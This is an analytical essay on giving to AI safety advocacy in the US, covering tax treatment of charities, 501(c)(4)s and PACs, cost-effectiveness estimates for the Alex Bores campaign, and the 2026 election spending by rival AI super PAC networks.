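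Private foundations have somewhat more freedom. They may fund non-partisan work by a 501(c)(4), but only through a procedure called expenditure responsibility, which requires them to oversee how the recipient uses the money. A foundation faces penalties if it lobbies or makes open-ended grants to organisations that are not charities, and it may not fund political organisations. Many foundations give only to charities to avoid these complications.

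Employer matching can matter more than the deduction. If an employer matches gifts to charities dollar for dollar but not gifts to 501(c)(4)s, the break-even multiple doubles. Even the non-itemiser in the table would need a lobbying group to do about twice as much good per dollar as a charity. This assumes the employer's money would otherwise have done nothing useful.

Williams estimated that donor-advised funds, foundations and corporate matching together make up about 38% of American giving. Congressional Research Service figures suggest a similar share. Foundations gave $110 billion and companies $44 billion in 2024, and donor-advised funds recommended $54.8 billion in grants in 2023. The total is about 35% of the $592.5 billion that Americans gave in 2024, although it mixes two years and includes corporate giving other than matching. The share may well be higher in AI safety, where Todd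 attributed more than half of philanthropic funding to a single foundation.

Individuals can give ordinary savings to any of these groups, an advantage mainly over institutions that can give only to charities. The April essay overstated this advantage by describing individuals as the only donors free of both legal and reputational obstacles, since SFF, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have all made large gifts to 501(c)(4)s. Many wealthy individuals have also given up this freedom by pledging assets to charities. Neyman noted that a lot of the stock held by Anthropic's staff is pledged this way. If so, the large donations expected from the company may do more for research charities than for lobbying groups.

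Dickens had given up the same freedom on a smaller scale. Because most of his giving money was in a donor-advised fund, he kept two lists in 2025, one of charities and one of recipients whose donors get no deduction. PauseAI US ranked first among the charities. The second list covered four lobbying groups (the AI Policy Network, ARI, ControlAI and Encode) and two congressional campaigns. The money in his fund could not go to ControlAI, so he would need to ask whether ControlAI was 1.52 times as good as PauseAI US only when giving from his other savings or before paying more into the fund.

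### Gifts to candidates and PACs

Gifts to candidates and PACs aren't tax-deductible either, and the rules are stricter than for gifts to a 501(c)(4). In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a congressional candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. A candidate who lost the primary had to return the general election half. An ordinary PAC can accept up to $5,000 a year from each person, while a super PAC has no cap. Only US citizens and permanent residents may make these gifts.

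The caps help explain why someone at ARI told Dickens that its PAC depended on small donors. An individual can give an ordinary PAC only $5,000 a year, so the PAC needs at least 200 donors to raise $1 million in a year. ARI's PAC could be short of money even while ARI was well funded. But Dickens's source had a stake in the answer, and a shortage of eligible money does not show what the PAC achieves with the money it gets.

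Donors to PACs and campaigns also give up their privacy. Political organisations must report their contributions, whereas donors to 501(c)(4)s remain relatively anonymous, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background* (2022) explains. Neyman warned donors that a public record of giving to Democrats could count against them if they later applied for a job in the Trump administration. His best guess was that officials were already considering donations when filling some posts.

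He estimated when the risk was worth taking. He put the chance of a future administration that discriminated in this way at 50%, and the chance that a donation would then keep a technical researcher from getting a job at 20%, or 10% overall. For policy researchers, he doubled the overall chance to 20%. To estimate the expected harm, he multiplied the overall chance by p, the chance that the donor would seek a government job, and by r, the value of having that person in government relative to the value of electing the candidate. He guessed that giving $7,000 to this candidate and to similar ones later would do about 0.2% as much good as electing the candidate. By these estimates, a technical researcher should give if p × r is below 2%, and a policy researcher if it is below 1%.

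Neyman thought a typical technical researcher was well under the threshold and a typical policy researcher was close to it. Smaller gifts look worse by this estimate, because a $250 gift does far less good than a $7,000 one but may do nearly as much harm to a career. He therefore advised people in the field with no recent record of giving to Democrats not to make small political gifts. All of his inputs were guesses, and he said he was unsure of the result.

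Some advisers think political donations are worth the extra trouble. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The April essay repeated his estimate without verification but still recommended 501(c)(4)s to most readers. Because of the caps, a donor giving $20,000 directly to campaigns would have to split it among several candidates.

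### Legal form or type of work

In reply to the April essay, Dickens said the important distinction was between research and advocacy, not between 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s. He pointed out that several charities do advocacy, including PauseAI US, Palisade Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Lobbying is only one kind of advocacy, and he was unsure whether it does more good than the kinds open to charities.

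The essay's author agreed that the type of work mattered more than legal form, but defended using legal form as a rough guide to who else could fund a group. Charities that do advocacy can apply to foundations and receive money from donor-advised funds and matching schemes, while 501(c)(4)s largely cannot. The author therefore expected an individual's dollar to make the most difference at a 501(c)(4), and also suspected that direct lobbying was underfunded for the good it did, partly because it was so hard to fund.

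Dickens accepted that 501(c)(4)s were at a disadvantage but doubted that this explained much. He thought all the charities he had named were short of money, except perhaps MIRI, because most large funders disliked advocacy about extinction risk whatever its legal form. The case of PauseAI US supports his view, since foundations could legally fund it but he reported in late 2025 that no grantmaker did. SFF's grants to CAIS also support it, since the lobbying arm received more than the charity. Legal form determines what a donor-advised fund can pay for, but it is a poor guide to which groups need the money.

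## Whether the groups got results, and how advocacy can backfire

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025, within a year of Mowshowitz's "High" confidence grade. Williams afterwards published an account of its work. In two years its employees held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. One edit widened the powers of a safety office, and another protected safety officials' funding. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices named it in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican and one of the two candidates it endorsed, later wrote to AI executives in language that echoed the group's candidate survey.

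Most of these are activities rather than results, and Williams admitted that nobody really knows what they achieved. An edit to a draft matters only if that bill, or a later one that copies it, becomes law. Williams argued that the group was building relationships that would have been useful at a critical moment. That may be true, but any lobbying group with few results could make the same argument.

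The group also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told Williams that these problems, more than any general dislike of advocacy, explained why the group lost its funding, and Williams came to give the problems more weight. None of them said the group had done net harm, though they may have hesitated to say that to a former employee. Mowshowitz had graded the group on its model bill, but a well-drafted bill is little evidence that an organisation can hire and manage people.

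Funders had two worries about advocacy in general. One was that a weak group uses up time that lawmakers would otherwise give to a better one. Williams replied that causes compete with each other for attention more than groups within a cause do. He gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at the group's demonstration day and later went to other AI safety events, but one congressman is weak evidence. Green-Lowe's own estimate of how little time congressional staff have for AI also supports the funders, because a poor meeting would use up much of the time available to the next advocate.

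The other worry was that clumsy advocacy could entrench a bad policy or make AI safety a partisan issue. Williams shared this worry and said the group had built relationships with offices in both parties because of it. But AI was entering politics anyway, so careful advocacy had to be compared with a debate that lacked it. Williams accepted that the risk justified a higher bar for funding advocacy than for funding research, but thought funders had set that bar too high.

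### Results in California and Congress

The surviving groups have achieved more, mostly in state law. Encode and the CAIS Action Fund both sponsored SB 1047, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it because he thought it was too broad and feared it would stifle innovation, as Rogelberg recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). A year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 Neyman called SB 53 the best AI safety bill passed anywhere in the country.

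Encode is on the public record as a sponsor of both bills, but its share of the credit is unclear because state senator Scott Wiener wrote them and Anthropic endorsed the second. A donor can be confident that Encode took part in a successful effort, but much less confident that the bill would have failed without it.

The same difficulty applies to the federal fight of 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years. ARI and Encode opposed the ban, but so did many state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors. In July, after a compromise between two Republican senators collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. A margin that wide usually means the outcome was settled before the vote, in private conversations. The win was also incomplete, because President Trump signed an executive order that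 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress has passed some AI legislation, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. By early December 2026, it had not passed a law on catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced systems. None had become law, but none would override stronger state laws, so on that question, at least, the proposals matched the groups' position.

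Mowshowitz credited CAIS with a larger effect on policy, partly because of achievements he could not disclose. Such achievements are plausible, since few lawmakers say publicly that a lobbyist changed their minds. But failures stay hidden too, and the people who know about the successes are often friends or funders of the group. The public record supports the more modest claim that these groups helped pass one significant state law and helped block one federal ban.

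### The estimate for Alex Bores

Some donors concluded that changing who sits in Congress was better than lobbying its current members. In October 2025 Neyman urged readers to give to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for the House of Representatives in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to take the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated that about $105,000 in additional donations before the end of the year would raise that chance by one percentage point.

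Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, and a cost of $300 to gain one vote through advertising. At that rate, $300,000 would gain 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $188,000 per point. Neyman counted early gifts as twice as valuable, because strong fundraising figures attract endorsements and discourage rivals, which halved the cost to $94,000. He then cut the value of a gift by 10% in case extra money for Bores drew more attacks from the industry, which raised the cost to about $104,000. For gifts on the day of the announcement, he used a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 2, which lowered the cost to roughly $85,000.

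The value of a win is much more speculative. Neyman assumed that the difference between wise and unwise decisions by the US government was worth 5 percentage points of existential risk. He attributed a tenth of that to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

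By these figures, a $7,000 gift in late 2025 raised Bores's chances by about 0.07 percentage points and cut existential risk by about 1 in 7.5 million.

Dickens rebuilt the first half of the estimate and thought it very reasonable. His main change was to replace single numbers with ranges. For gifts on launch day, Neyman thought there was an even chance that the true cost was between about $40,000 and $170,000 a point. Dickens's corresponding range was $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the extra width came from the cost of a vote, on which he had spent 15 minutes looking for research. He also thought 10% was too small an allowance for extra opposition, though he worried less about super PACs because he mistakenly believed they could not advertise for or against particular candidates. He did not check the second half, which estimated how a seat in Congress affects existential risk.

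Neyman's later claim that gifts to Bores were 25 times as effective as gifts to a standard AI safety charity depends heavily on that second half, and also on his view of the future. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at only 20%. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, raising the second by one percentage point helps 3.75 times as much as raising the first by one (0.75 ÷ 0.20), and he expected an able and honest legislator to help with the second. For donors who care only about preventing a takeover, he cut the multiple from 25 to about 10.

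By the following April, the estimated cost of improving Bores's chances had risen. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) raises Bores's odds of winning to 30%, partly because attack ads had brought him favourable news coverage. But Neyman now expected $3,500 to gain about five votes and add a little over 0.01 percentage points to those odds, or just under $350,000 a point. Each further dollar had less effect because outside groups had spent more than Neyman had foreseen. He still considered donating to Bores the best opportunity available.

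### What the primary result can show

Micah Lasher won the election on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. The loss is weak evidence against Neyman's estimate that Bores had a 30% chance of winning, which implied a 70% chance of losing. A forecaster who had given Bores a 10% chance of winning would have put the chance of a loss at 90%, so the result favors that forecaster over Neyman by a ratio of only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. One election also can't show what an extra $3,500 did, because nobody can observe the same election without the money.

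The race is better evidence about the price of votes. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores and the industry's Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg, while Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher. The total was $37 million in a district where about 90,000 people had voted in recent primaries, or roughly $400 per voter. Nearly all voters had presumably seen the advertisements already. Neyman's original figure of $300 a vote was probably much too low by the end of the race, as he had partly recognised in April.

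Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He may know the subject less well or give it less time, but electing Bores would have helped only as much as he was better than Lasher on AI. If that difference was small, Neyman's guess that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI was too high. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) doubted that any one junior member would have an enormous effect on AI law in the next couple of years.

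Neyman also wanted a win because he thought Leading the Future was trying to make an example of Bores so that other politicians would avoid AI safety. His friends in Washington told him it was working, and that advisers were already warning members of Congress not to take positions in favour of AI safety. This is again private information, and the public signs are mixed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not treat the result as a sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety, and members of Congress were still proposing strong bills that December.

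### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. Its main opponent is the network of super PACs around Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards.

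Many reporters described the Bores race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, which had given Public First Action $20 million. But Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this condition only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the many articles that assumed the money would pay for campaigning. The mistake probably helped Public First Action by making it look better able to compete with Leading the Future than it was. The condition still allows some political activity. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards,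 and tax rules may treat that as education.

Other people must therefore have paid for the network's election work, and many of them are anonymous. Transformer calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs. Six individuals had given to the PACs under their own names. The largest of these donors was Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher, who gave $500,000. Leading the Future discloses every donor to its super PAC, but it also funds a 501(c)(4) that does not. Transformer wrote that Public First Action's secrecy seemed inconsistent with its first policy demand, which is transparency from AI companies. Cohen said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard".

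By late June the safety side had spent more on the elections than the industry side, nearly $28 million against $22 million. About two thirds of its money, $19 million, went on Bores's race. That would have funded the Center for AI Policy, at its 2025 target budget, for almost twelve years.

Both networks won most of their primaries. In July CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and two had yet to face voters, while Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races, in which it backed Bores. These totals are weak evidence of influence, because a PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Irwin, in *What the first AI elections tell us*, found that Leading the Future had backed safe winners while Public First had chosen closer races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much the choice of races matters.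 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

The November elections went badly for both networks' Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Their largest general election spending was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats also won control of Congress, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), and a national swing of that kind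 would have beaten many of these Republicans regardless of who funded their advertisements. AI was also a minor issue for most voters. It ranked 29th out of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people cited by Rogelberg, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's.

### Whether the spending made AI safety more partisan

Each super PAC network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and their most expensive fight was between Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the industry's groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, though people can object to a data centre nearby without wanting rules against catastrophic risk. Lasher's victory speech suggests that safety advocates also risk being seen as part of the industry.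 He told both "big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them.

Individual donors leaned more toward one party. The two candidates Neyman recommended most strongly, Bores and Wiener, are both Democrats, and each had become known for sponsoring an AI safety bill. If people worried about AI give mainly to Democrats, Republicans have some reason to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Public First Action tried to avoid this by supporting Republicans as well, but drew criticism for doing so. One reader of Transformer complained that the group had funded Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety, and that its spending in contested primaries had alienated possible allies on the left.

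Advocacy may also have helped create its own opposition. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group represents technology companies, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's efforts to pass state AI laws and might not exist without them. He has an interest in blaming the other side, and an industry with this much at stake would probably have entered politics sooner or later. But if he is even partly right, winning in the states also helped create an opponent with more than $100 million.

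Votes in Congress would be the best evidence of a growing party divide, but there have been too few on AI safety to compare. The clearest one, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, came a month before Leading the Future was founded.
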